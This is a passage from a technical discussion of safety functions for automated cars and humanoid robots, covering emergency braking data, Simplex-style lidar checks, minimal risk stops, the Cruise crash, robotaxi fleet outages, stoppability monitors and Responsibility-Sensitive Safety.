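Systems like Volvo's are now common in cars, so researchers can measure their effect in real traffic. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without them. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind about 20 per cent more often. If the two kinds of crash were equally common without these systems, the total would fall by about 15 per cent.

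The increase in crashes from behind is consistent with the concern about false stops, but necessary stops can also cause such crashes. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that emergency braking with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by about 27 per cent. She found no reduction in the dark on roads without street lighting.

All these cars had human drivers, whose typical errors differ from those of a learned controller. An emergency braking system's camera works just as well when the driver is looking at a phone, but low sun may blind both it and an automated car's own cameras. The figures show that emergency braking helps human drivers, but they don't measure how much it would help an automated car.

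NHTSA, the American road safety agency, has also investigated false activations. In February 2022 it opened investigations into unexpected braking, covering about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints and 416,000 Teslas after 354 complaints. In the Teslas, the braking occurred while driver-assistance functions were in use. In 2024 the agency widened the Honda investigation to nearly 3 million cars. Complaints cannot provide a rate of false stops per kilometre, because most drivers do not report harmless stops.

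NHTSA issued the U.S. safety standard FMVSS 127 in May 2024. Its November amendments, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), summarize the requirements. All new light vehicles must have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking for both vehicles and pedestrians. In one test, a pedestrian emerges from behind an obstruction. The standard doesn't prescribe a technology for meeting its performance requirements, so manufacturers may use learned components.

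It also tests for false braking, with a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. Both tests are sensible given how radar works, but passing them is weak evidence of how a system behaves in ordinary driving. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system makes fewer than one false stop per million kilometres, a manufacturer would need to record 3 million kilometres without one.

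The rule's future is uncertain. NHTSA gave most manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply, with an exception for small ones. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and three days later the incoming administration ordered a freeze on new regulations. NHTSA then postponed the amendments. The court suspended the case at the end of February 2025 while the government reviewed the rule. In spring 2026 the case was still suspended and the 2029 deadline was still in force.

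### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture, in which a simple verified system overrides a complex one, to obstacle detection. Bansal and colleagues chose to target missed obstacles after looking at public investigation reports on four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In three of them, the car had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe.

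The design has two layers. An ordinary automated driving system with neural networks, in their case Baidu's Apollo 5.0, drives the car. A safety layer runs the lidar method described above and works as follows:

1. It compares the obstacles that the lidar method has found with those that the networks have found.
2. If the networks have missed one, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could be in the same place before the car could stop.
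3. If so, it applies the emergency brakes. It releases them if the networks detect the obstacle after all.

The safety layer also limits the car's speed so that it can always stop within the distance at which the lidar method is certain to detect an obstacle. If *D* is that distance less a safety margin, *a* the braking deceleration and *L* the delay before braking starts, the highest safe speed is

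*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

In the simulations of Bansal and colleagues, this speed was 17.71 metres a second, or 64 kilometres an hour. That implies a *D* of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a nominal range of 100 metres. The lidar might still detect the back of a car beyond *D*, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will.

The result also depends on two favourable assumptions, a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, which requires a dry road, and a delay of 0.01 seconds, although the safety layer's computing alone took up to 0.05 seconds in the paper's measurements. Allowing half a second for sensing, computing and the build-up of brake force lowers the limit to 52 kilometres an hour. If a wet road also reduces the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the limit drops to 40 kilometres an hour.

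### How well the lidar check works

To test the lidar method on real data, Bansal and colleagues picked 16 clear-weather scenes at random from Waymo's dataset. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that were far enough away for the method to work and posed a risk of collision. In an automatic comparison, 7,402 of them counted as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to the method splitting one vehicle into two, and concluded that it had missed none of the obstacles.

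This result is strong, but the dataset counts the same vehicle again in every frame, so its 16 scenes provide far fewer than 7,565 independent tests. The researchers also judged the doubtful cases themselves and did not report how often the method detected an obstacle where there was none.

They also ran 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at various speeds and distances. In a third of the runs, they removed the stationary vehicle from the networks' output. The safety layer then did as well as a car that braked from the first moment at speeds below 64 kilometres an hour, but had more collisions above that speed.

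The design relies on the argument that a car can avoid collisions without classifying objects, because it will not hit anything if it stays out of all occupied space. This is correct, but it requires knowing which space will be occupied at each future moment. A parked truck's present position is enough, but for a pedestrian the safety layer has to allow for everywhere the person could reach while the car is stopping, so the car would again brake for many people on the pavement. The formal guarantee therefore covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away.

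The safety layer also does not act when the networks have detected an object but wrongly predicted its path. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Once the networks detect the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because the layer cannot determine whether swerving or braking would endanger others more.

A check that only compared lists of detected objects might have found nothing wrong before the Tempe crash, which they list among the crashes that motivated the design. Uber's system had detected the woman and tracked her until the impact. Volvo's braking system would have acted because it assessed the danger independently of Uber's software.

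### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex can make a car very hesitant, because the safety layer has no information about lanes and may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) lets the safety layer use lane boundaries detected by a neural network. When the driving system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes if it is in the car's own lane, releases the throttle if it is in a neighbouring lane and otherwise ignores it. The safety layer can also report an obstacle to the driving system, giving it a chance to plan a way round before the safety layer brakes.

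They tested the lane information in simulation, on an empty road in daylight, with ten runs for each design and situation. They again made the driving system miss a stationary obstacle.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driving system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
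| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex therefore made a false stop in nine out of ten runs in the right-hand column, and the lane information prevented most of these. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither design completed the route, because each run ended once the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the researchers reported the obstacle to the driving system. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs, because it sometimes changed lanes early enough.

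Using a network's output inside a safety function breaks the usual rule of separation. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is acceptable if the network's task is independent of the task the safety layer checks. They forbid using anything that feeds into obstacle detection, since one error could then cause errors in both layers. They allow lane detection because it and obstacle detection don't use each other's results. They add that an automated car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

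The comparison with brakes is generous, because engineers can analyse how brakes fail. Independence is also doubtful in the experiment, because both results came from one learned model using the same camera and lidar data. Glare on the camera could make the model miss a pedestrian and misplace the lane boundary at the same time. The safety layer might then assign the pedestrian to the next lane and only release the throttle.

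The researchers' formulas give the probability of an unsafe action when both tasks have failed. Suppose, for illustration, that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action with probability 0.2, that an unchecked missed obstacle does so with probability 0.5, and that the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. The probability of an unsafe action is then 0.6 for the driving system alone, 0.2 with Perception Simplex and 0.4 with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers regard such double failures as outside the guarantee of either design. But whether the smoother ride is worth the extra risk depends on how often they happen, which the experiments did not measure.

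Both designs leave many of the hazards on a street uncovered.

| Situation | Effect of the lidar check |
|---|---|
| The networks miss a stationary truck, and the car is below the safe speed | The car stops in time |
| The networks miss the truck, and the car is above the safe speed | The car brakes but may still hit it |
| The networks detect a pedestrian but expect her to wait | None |
| A cyclist whom the networks have missed rides across the car's path | The car may brake, but without a guarantee |
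| A child is standing behind a parked van | None until the child appears |

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the restriction to stationary and receding obstacles matters less on motorways, where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But a car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour would need guaranteed detection at 91 metres instead of 21 to stop in time, assuming hard braking after a half-second delay. Other drivers can also cut in from the side.

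In town, hidden pedestrians are the harder problem. Perception Simplex does not need to detect an object completely hidden behind a van, because a car that avoids the van also avoids whatever is behind it, as long as the hidden object stays there. If a child runs out 8 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, and the brakes take effect after half a second, the car will still be doing about 48 when it reaches the child. At 30 kilometres an hour, it would slow to about 12. No sensor on the car can detect the child earlier, so the only protection is to slow down before reaching the van.

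## When stopping is not safe

Most machine safety functions are designed for fail-passive machines, such as a bolted-down robot arm, which are safe once they stop or lose power. Other machines can still be dangerous in that state. A car that brakes to avoid an unexpected obstacle becomes an obstacle to other traffic, so its safety depends on where it stops. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and an aircraft that loses power cannot stay in the air.

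### The minimal risk condition

For automated vehicles, engineers usually aim for a *minimal risk condition* instead of a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. This is a weaker requirement than a safe state because the risk only has to fall, and how far it falls depends on where the car stops.

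| Where the car stops | What it needs to get there | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Other vehicles may hit it from behind, and it blocks the road |
| On the shoulder | Also a view of the neighbouring lanes and a gap in the traffic | Traffic passes close by, and passengers may step out into it |
| Off the road, in a car park for example | Nearly everything that normal driving needs, perhaps for several kilometres | Little |

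Suppose a motorway lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour. If a car stops there for ten minutes, 250 drivers have to avoid it. If one driver in 10,000 fails to do so, the chance of a collision is about 2.5 per cent per stop. The shoulder is safer, but a car that starts at 120 kilometres an hour and takes 15 seconds to reach it may travel up to 500 metres on the way. If its cameras have failed, it has to change lanes over that distance without a clear view of the traffic.

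The best place to stop depends on what has gone wrong. A car with a faulty door sensor can still drive to a car park, but one that can no longer detect other vehicles may have to brake in its lane. Designers can reduce the need for this by having the car continually plan a path to the shoulder while its sensors work. If they fail, a backup controller can follow the last stored path for a few seconds, although the path becomes less reliable as surrounding traffic moves.

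### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024), a filing with a Californian regulator, contains a law firm's investigation report and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The pedestrian had entered a crossing against the signal and paused in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 35 kilometres an hour and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi was travelling at about 31 kilometres an hour and began to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit her. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her only by braking no later than the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, so a human driver would probably have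 hit her too.

What followed was avoidable.

| Seconds after the impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the pedestrian |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

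The response of Cruise's software depended partly on where the impact had occurred. A frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, but the software registered a side impact, so it pulled the car over to the edge of the road. It determined the location of the impact from its record of tracked objects. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking had only the woman's raised leg in view, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car.

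The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software determined that the car had not yet reached an acceptable stopping place. The car accelerated to about 12 kilometres an hour. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not track them.

Pulling over is sensible after a light scrape with another car, because it clears the lane. This design was weak because the choice between staying put and pulling over relied on the same tracking that had just failed. A simpler rule would have kept the car stationary after any impact with something other than a vehicle until a person had checked. The software would not have needed to recognize a pedestrian, since its collision response already treated every non-vehicle as a pedestrian. Some cars would then block a lane after hitting a traffic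 cone, but that is a minor drawback.

The wheel-speed check that ended the dragging didn't need cameras or lidar, but it acted four seconds after the car started moving again. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later, accusing the company of not disclosing the second movement. The law firm found that Cruise's leaders had known about the dragging by the morning after it happened but had relied on a video to inform officials. It also found that connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

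### When a whole fleet stops

A stop that causes little trouble when one car makes it can block traffic when many cars make it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

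If 300 cars each request help once every two hours and each answer takes one minute, three people can just about handle the load. If a power cut makes each car request help six times an hour, answering them takes 30 people. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should prevent a repeat of the backlog, but it does not help if the cars lose contact altogether. The actual power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis obstructing roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.

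A larger stoppage followed in China on 31 March 2026, when more than 100 robotaxis operated by the technology company Baidu halted in Wuhan because of what police called a system malfunction. The Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026) reports that some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

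A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stoppage to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered each car's minimal-risk response to stop where it was. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for nearly two hours. This account is plausible but unconfirmed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the cars had returned to some outlying districts in August, but that Baidu had still not published the cause.

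If the commentary is right, every car may have done exactly what its designers intended. A risk assessment for a single car would not expose the problem. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 independently stops in its lane once in 10,000 hours. The fleet averages one stop every ten hours, and one recovery crew can deal with them all. A lost connection that stops 100 cars together every 1,000 hours produces the same average number of stops, but the operator would need 100 crews at once. Common causes of failure therefore matter across a fleet, as they do for two valves in a plant. One remedy is to let each car drive itself to a suitable stopping place without the connection, and a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection on their own.

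### A humanoid behind a light curtain

Walking robots in factories pose the same problem, because a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors and balancing software are running. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the *fail-passive gap*. To find exactly where conventional methods stop working, they built an otherwise ordinary safety function for a Unitree G1, a small commercial humanoid.

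The robot carries a one-inch cube from one point on a conveyor to another in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres. The conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guards the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The controller uses PROFIsafe, a protocol that adds error checks and a watchdog timer to ordinary network messages. A program on the robot's computer receives the command and signals the walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The robot also stands still if the radio link fails, and it may move again only after someone acknowledges the stop by hand.

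For comparison, Ding and colleagues used the Siemens reference design for an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors cut the power.

| Part of the safety function | PFH by ISO 13849-1 | PFH by IEC 62061 | Equivalent in the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Light curtain and emergency stop; engineers can assess them |
| Logic | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety controller; engineers can assess it |
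| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, the robot's computer and its walking software; no PFH for the whole |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ | None |

With the contactors included, the reference design has roughly one dangerous failure every 9,000 to 16,000 years, depending on the standard used. These figures do not apply to the parts in the humanoid cell. Engineers could calculate new ones for the light curtain and the safety controller, but not for the robot's reaction, because nobody has established how often the software fails to bring the robot to a standing stop, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated hardware.

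The reaction also takes up most of the stopping time.

| Step | Time (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| The light curtain responds | 11 |
| The input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 |
| The safety controller runs its program | 15 to 40 |
| The radio link transmits the command | 30 to 39, with a watchdog limit of 192 |
| The robot's computer receives it | 5 to 20 |
| The robot comes to a stand | 300 to 1,000 |

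Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds with the measured radio delay of 39 milliseconds. If the message arrives only just within the watchdog limit, the total is about 1.27 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, a person covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2 metres in the longer. The light curtain must be at least that far from the robot, plus the allowance for reaching through it. Both distances exceed the shorter side of the workspace, and they increase if the robot may be walking towards the curtain.

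Better measurements alone would not close the gap. Stopping an ordinary machine harder is usually safer for people nearby, but a humanoid that stops too hard may fall. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first. It must then keep balancing for as long as the stop lasts, whereas an open contactor keeps an ordinary machine's power off without any software.

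The only stopping results published so far are encouraging but few. Researchers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds every time. From these 12 successes, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 22 per cent.

How much the gap matters depends on which software has failed. If a learned controller sends the robot to the wrong workstation, separate walking software can still bring it to a standing stop, and the light curtain works as a backstop, though its reliability is unknown. If the walking software has failed, the stop command relies on the same software that caused the danger.

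A plant could instead cut the power, as it would for an arm, and let the robot fall. This protects people as long as nobody is close enough for the robot to hit them. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and might take a second to fall, so the curtain would have to be some 3 metres away to allow for a person who keeps walking towards the robot. The falls would damage robots, and the distance would take up floor space and rule out the shared workspaces for which companies want humanoids. But the reaction would again be a power cut, which engineers know how to assess.

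### Predicting whether a robot can still stop

*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current position and motion. The researchers took states from a task in which a G1 humanoid fetched an object from a conveyor cart and carried it elsewhere. They started a simulation from each state and ran a fixed stopping controller, labelling the state safe if the robot reached a standing pose without falling or hitting anything. They trained the network on these labels and focused further simulations on the kinds of states it got wrong.

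The network's threshold sets the balance between missed dangers and false alarms. At the strictest setting tested in simulation, the network detected 99.4 per cent of unsafe states but recognized only 62 per cent of safe ones. At a more balanced setting, both figures were about 94 per cent. On recordings from the real robot, it detected 94.1 per cent of unsafe states and recognized 70 per cent of safe ones. In another simulation, greater floor friction reduced the share of unsafe states detected from 89 to 75 per cent, because the robot tripped in ways that were not in the training data.

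Sun and colleagues argue that catching over 99 per cent of unsafe states meets the risk reduction requirements of SIL 2. A miss rate of 0.6 per cent falls within the SIL 2 band for low demand, but it comes from a simulation at a setting that would cause constant false stops. On the real recordings, the network missed 5.9 per cent of unsafe states, which would fall within the band for SIL 1. A SIL also depends on how engineers develop the system and how its hardware fails, which this test does not cover. Ding and colleagues, who include three of the Siemens researchers who worked on the monitor, conclude that such a monitor cannot by itself provide a certifiable argument.

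Recognizing an unsafe state may also be too late to help, because by definition the robot can no longer stop reliably from there. The warning has to come while a stop would still work, and accuracy on individual states does not measure whether the warning comes in time.

*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by giving the robot a second option, a controlled descent to the floor. A learned controller tries to stop the robot upright, and two learned estimators assess its chances. If either estimate has been unfavourable in any of the last five control steps (a tenth of a second), the robot switches to a damping mode and sinks to the floor. The stopping controller succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 simulated attempts that started from recorded human movements. Its success rate was above 94 per cent at speeds below 2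 metres a second and declined at higher speeds.

In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, 797 would have ended in a fall. The estimators approved only 31 of these, or 3.9 per cent, but they also rejected 1,491 stops that would have succeeded.

| Rule | Failed attempts to stop upright | Deliberate descents to the floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always try to stop upright | 797 | 0 | 797 |
| Let the estimators decide | 31 | 2,257 | 2,288 |

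The robot therefore ends up on the floor nearly three times as often. This is worthwhile only if a deliberate descent does much less harm than a failed stop, which the researchers did not measure. They describe their damping mode as a basic placeholder for a better one. On a real G1, they triggered stops near the riskiest moments of five recorded movements, and in the hardest movement the robot fell in 28 of 30 trials.

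Both systems could make humanoids safer, for example by signaling the task controller to slow down before a stop becomes impossible. But relying on them to protect people would put a learned component inside the safety function, and the argument for a conventional backstop would no longer apply.

### ISO 25785-1

ISO is preparing a standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. According to the original proposal, in a notice from BSI, the existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not cover self-balancing mobile machines. The draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026 the standard was a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could still change.

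The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids, which would make a fall much worse. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into particular applications. It will matter a great deal for cells like the one at Siemens, where the safe distance depends on the layout as much as on the robot.

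### Aircraft

An aircraft has to land before it can stop, so its safety functions either keep it flying or bring it down somewhere acceptable. Some American F-16s have a conventional system that keeps them flying, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it into a climb. The pilot then takes over again. The system addresses only this hazard, so somebody still has to land the aircraft.

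Garmin's Autoland is an emergency system for light aircraft. If the pilot is incapacitated, a passenger can press a button, and the system selects a suitable airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a standstill. The task is demanding, but much of the information it requires is available in advance, such as runway measurements, and air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft away. Autoland still needs a working engine, control surfaces and navigation. A parachute for the whole aircraft needs none of these, but it needs enough height to open and gives no control over where the aircraft comes down.

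The choice between the two resembles a robotaxi's choice between stopping in a car park and stopping in its own lane, because more of the system has to be working to reach the better place. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on both the machine and its surroundings, and a designer has to check, for every failure that could trigger the safety function, whether the machine can still reach that state. Cruise's car needed to locate the pedestrian to choose the right stop, but it had just lost track of her. A humanoid needs its balancing software to stand still, even if that software is what failed. In such cases the last resort has to work without the lost ability, even if it blocks a lane or breaks the robot.

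## What supports the safety case in public places

A light curtain and a power switch can provide most of the safety case for a fenced robot arm, but no conventional function can do the same for a robotaxi. Emergency braking and lidar checks catch some stationary obstacles and some pedestrians, but they do not address most of the hazards that depend on what another road user will do next. Developers compensate with written rules for checking the learned driving system's plans, limits on speed, weight and area, and crash records. They must then persuade others that these measures together are sufficient.

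### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known checking rules are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, written at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems. The paper begins with a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway. It cannot prevent one of them from hitting it, so a car that had to rule out every collision could never go on the road. RSS therefore aims only to keep the car from causing a collision. Its rules turn the legal duty of care into formulas. The car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another.

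The first rule sets a minimum gap. The car in front may brake hard at any moment, and the car behind may still be accelerating when this happens. The gap has to be at least

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v* is the speed of the car behind, *ρ* its response time, *a* its highest acceleration during that time and *b* the braking it can be sure of afterwards. The car in front travels at speed *u* and brakes at no more than *B*.

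For example, two cars might be travelling at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. If the car behind brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the car in front at up to 8, the gap is 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. If the car behind can also brake at 8, the third term falls to 60.1 and the gap to about 19 metres.

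| Braking of the car behind (m/s²) | Braking of the car in front (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour at that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 19 | 4,490 |
| 4 | 8 | 79 | 1,280 |
| 4 | Stops instantly | 135 | 770 |

The last column, which assumes cars 5 metres long, shows why a developer would like to assume strong brakes. But if a car is following at 19 metres and a wet road limits its braking to 4 metres per second squared, it will hit a hard-braking car ahead while travelling about 47 kilometres an hour faster.

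The car behind also cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that their proof fails if *B* is too low, and that a very high *B* makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to choose the values. But a car can stop faster than any brakes allow, for instance by hitting a stationary truck. A follower that kept the full 79 metres and braked at 4 metres per second squared would then hit the wreck at about 76 kilometres an hour.

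*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies these rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. The theorem for approaching cars depends on the other driver braking too.

The proofs also assume that the positions and speeds of other vehicles are accurate. If perception places the car in front 10 metres too far away, the checker will accept a true gap of 69 metres instead of 79, and in the worst case the cars will collide at about 32 kilometres an hour. If perception misses the car, the checker cannot apply the formula to it.

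Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent systems to detect each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one fatality in a billion hours. The calculation holds if each system makes a dangerous error about once in 32,000 hours and the two err independently. But if even one in a thousand of those errors comes from fog or glare that blinds both systems, they would err together about once in 30 million hours instead of once in a billion.

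### The checking layers beside today's learned drivers

Mobileye still uses RSS alongside learned components and several kinds of sensor, and describes the model as encoding safety principles that "don't need to be learned". For perception and planning, it adds Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary system produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, the guardian checks whether that answer is valid, and the fallback supplies another if the guardian rejects it.

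The scheme is meant to reduce missed hazards without multiplying false stops. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond” / Amnon Shashua @ CES 2025* reports that a car that brakes whenever its camera, radar or lidar signals a need to brake will brake unnecessarily three times as often. A majority vote would avoid that, but there may be no majority when three systems give three different positions for the lane.

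According to Mobileye, the combination fails only about as often as two systems fail together, provided that failures are independent. If each system errs once in 1,000 cases, that gives at most about three failures per million. If 1 per cent of the primary's errors also cause the guardian to err, these shared errors add ten failures per million, more than three times the number from independent errors.

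Mobileye announced in *AV Safety* in May 2026 that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for Level 4, at which a car drives itself within set limits and needs no human on standby. The certification covers an approach rather than a finished vehicle, much as with the "safety concept" for NVIDIA's forklift.

NVIDIA puts two complete driving systems in one car: an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a driving plan, and a "safety-certified perception and planning stack". NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* refers to independent safety checks on the network. NVIDIA elsewhere describes the guardrails as "deterministic, rule-based functions", including perception and automatic emergency braking.

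Calling a system "deterministic" does not show that it is safe. A trained network that always gives the same output for the same input is deterministic, and it can still miss a pedestrian every time. NVIDIA also explains that the older generation of automated cars used several deep networks for perception. The classical stack probably does too, in which case engineers wrote its rules, but trained networks produce the list of objects to which those rules apply.

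Waymo goes furthest in using AI to check AI. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against end-to-end networks with no separate check and describes an onboard layer that examines every planned trajectory. The layer enforces limits from physics and traffic law and is supposed to act as a "hard backstop". It is also "AI-based" and uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

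This is reasonable, because a strict rule against crossing a solid line would trap the car behind every parked delivery van, and someone has to decide when crossing is acceptable. But a learned layer is not a conventional safety function, and it may not be fully independent. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model behind the driver produces both the trajectories and "signals for trajectory validation", and the smaller models in the car mirror its structure. If the validation layer relies on those signals, one missed object could affect both the plan and the check. Neither account gives a failure rate for the layer or the number of trajectories it rejects.

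| Developer | Checking layer | Written by engineers | Learned, or probably learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobileye | RSS, with guardian and fallback systems | The RSS rules | The perception that supplies positions and speeds |
| NVIDIA | A second perception and planning stack | The rules and driving limits | Probably the perception |
| GM | Guardrails on the planned path | Limits on physics, drivable space and safety margins | Perception results that the guardrails can use |
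| Waymo | A separate validation layer | Limits from physics and traffic law | Much of the layer itself |

The third row comes from GM's *Compound AI*. Zheng and colleagues propose that the perception system pass on its evidence and uncertainty with each object, and report "unknown" when conditions leave the range it was designed for, so that perception errors don't reach the checker unnoticed. This would help with blurred or ambiguous objects, but not when a network misses an object and reports an empty road with high confidence.

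### Limits on energy and place

Some developers avoid much of the problem by building machines that cannot hit anyone hard. The energies below are rough calculations from typical sizes.

| Machine | Mass and motion | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 4 kg at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 |
| Pavement delivery robot | 35 kg at 1.7 m/s | 50 |
| Light home humanoid, falling | 30 kg, centre of mass dropping 0.8 m | 240 |
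| Robotaxi | 2,300 kg at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) | 220,000 |

The delivery robot's figures are close to those of Starship Technologies' six-wheeled robots, which carry food and groceries at walking pace. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, such a robot stops in about 1.2 metres. A simple safety controller can enforce the speed limit using its own wheel sensors, and a software error cannot increase the robot's mass. A low-energy design therefore protects against hard impacts as well on a public pavement as in a factory, without requiring the robot to recognize people.

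Limiting a robot's impact energy does not help with hazards that have little to do with energy. In October 2019 the University of Pittsburgh paused a trial of Starship's robots after a student who uses a wheelchair reported that one had stood still on the kerb ramp she needed, leaving her in the road. People can also trip over a stationary robot or swerve to avoid one at a crossing. The operator gives up range and speed for the protection the limit does provide, and a delivery 3 kilometres away takes half an hour.

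Manufacturers of home robots make a similar trade-off by limiting weight and strength. The company 1X designed its NEO humanoid to weigh about 30 kilograms, with soft coverings and tendon-driven joints. Contact force limits like those used in factories would then protect an adult the robot bumps into. But the energy of a fall depends on the robot's weight and height, so limiting its walking speed hardly reduces that energy, and the robot may fall on a toddler. Even a weak robot can spill boiling water or leave a stove on. The manufacturer can forbid the robot from handling hot pans, but enforcing the ban normally requires a learned component to recognize them. A robot too weak to hurt anyone also can't do some of the most useful work, such as helping a person out of bed.

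Robotaxis are too heavy and fast for this method, so their operators restrict where and when they drive. Engineers call the permitted roads, speeds and weather the *operational design domain*. Waymo opens one city at a time and uses detailed maps as an additional source of information, which is particularly useful in poor visibility. Waymo opened its Dallas service to the general public in August 2026 but still planned driverless testing on freeways before taking riders on them.

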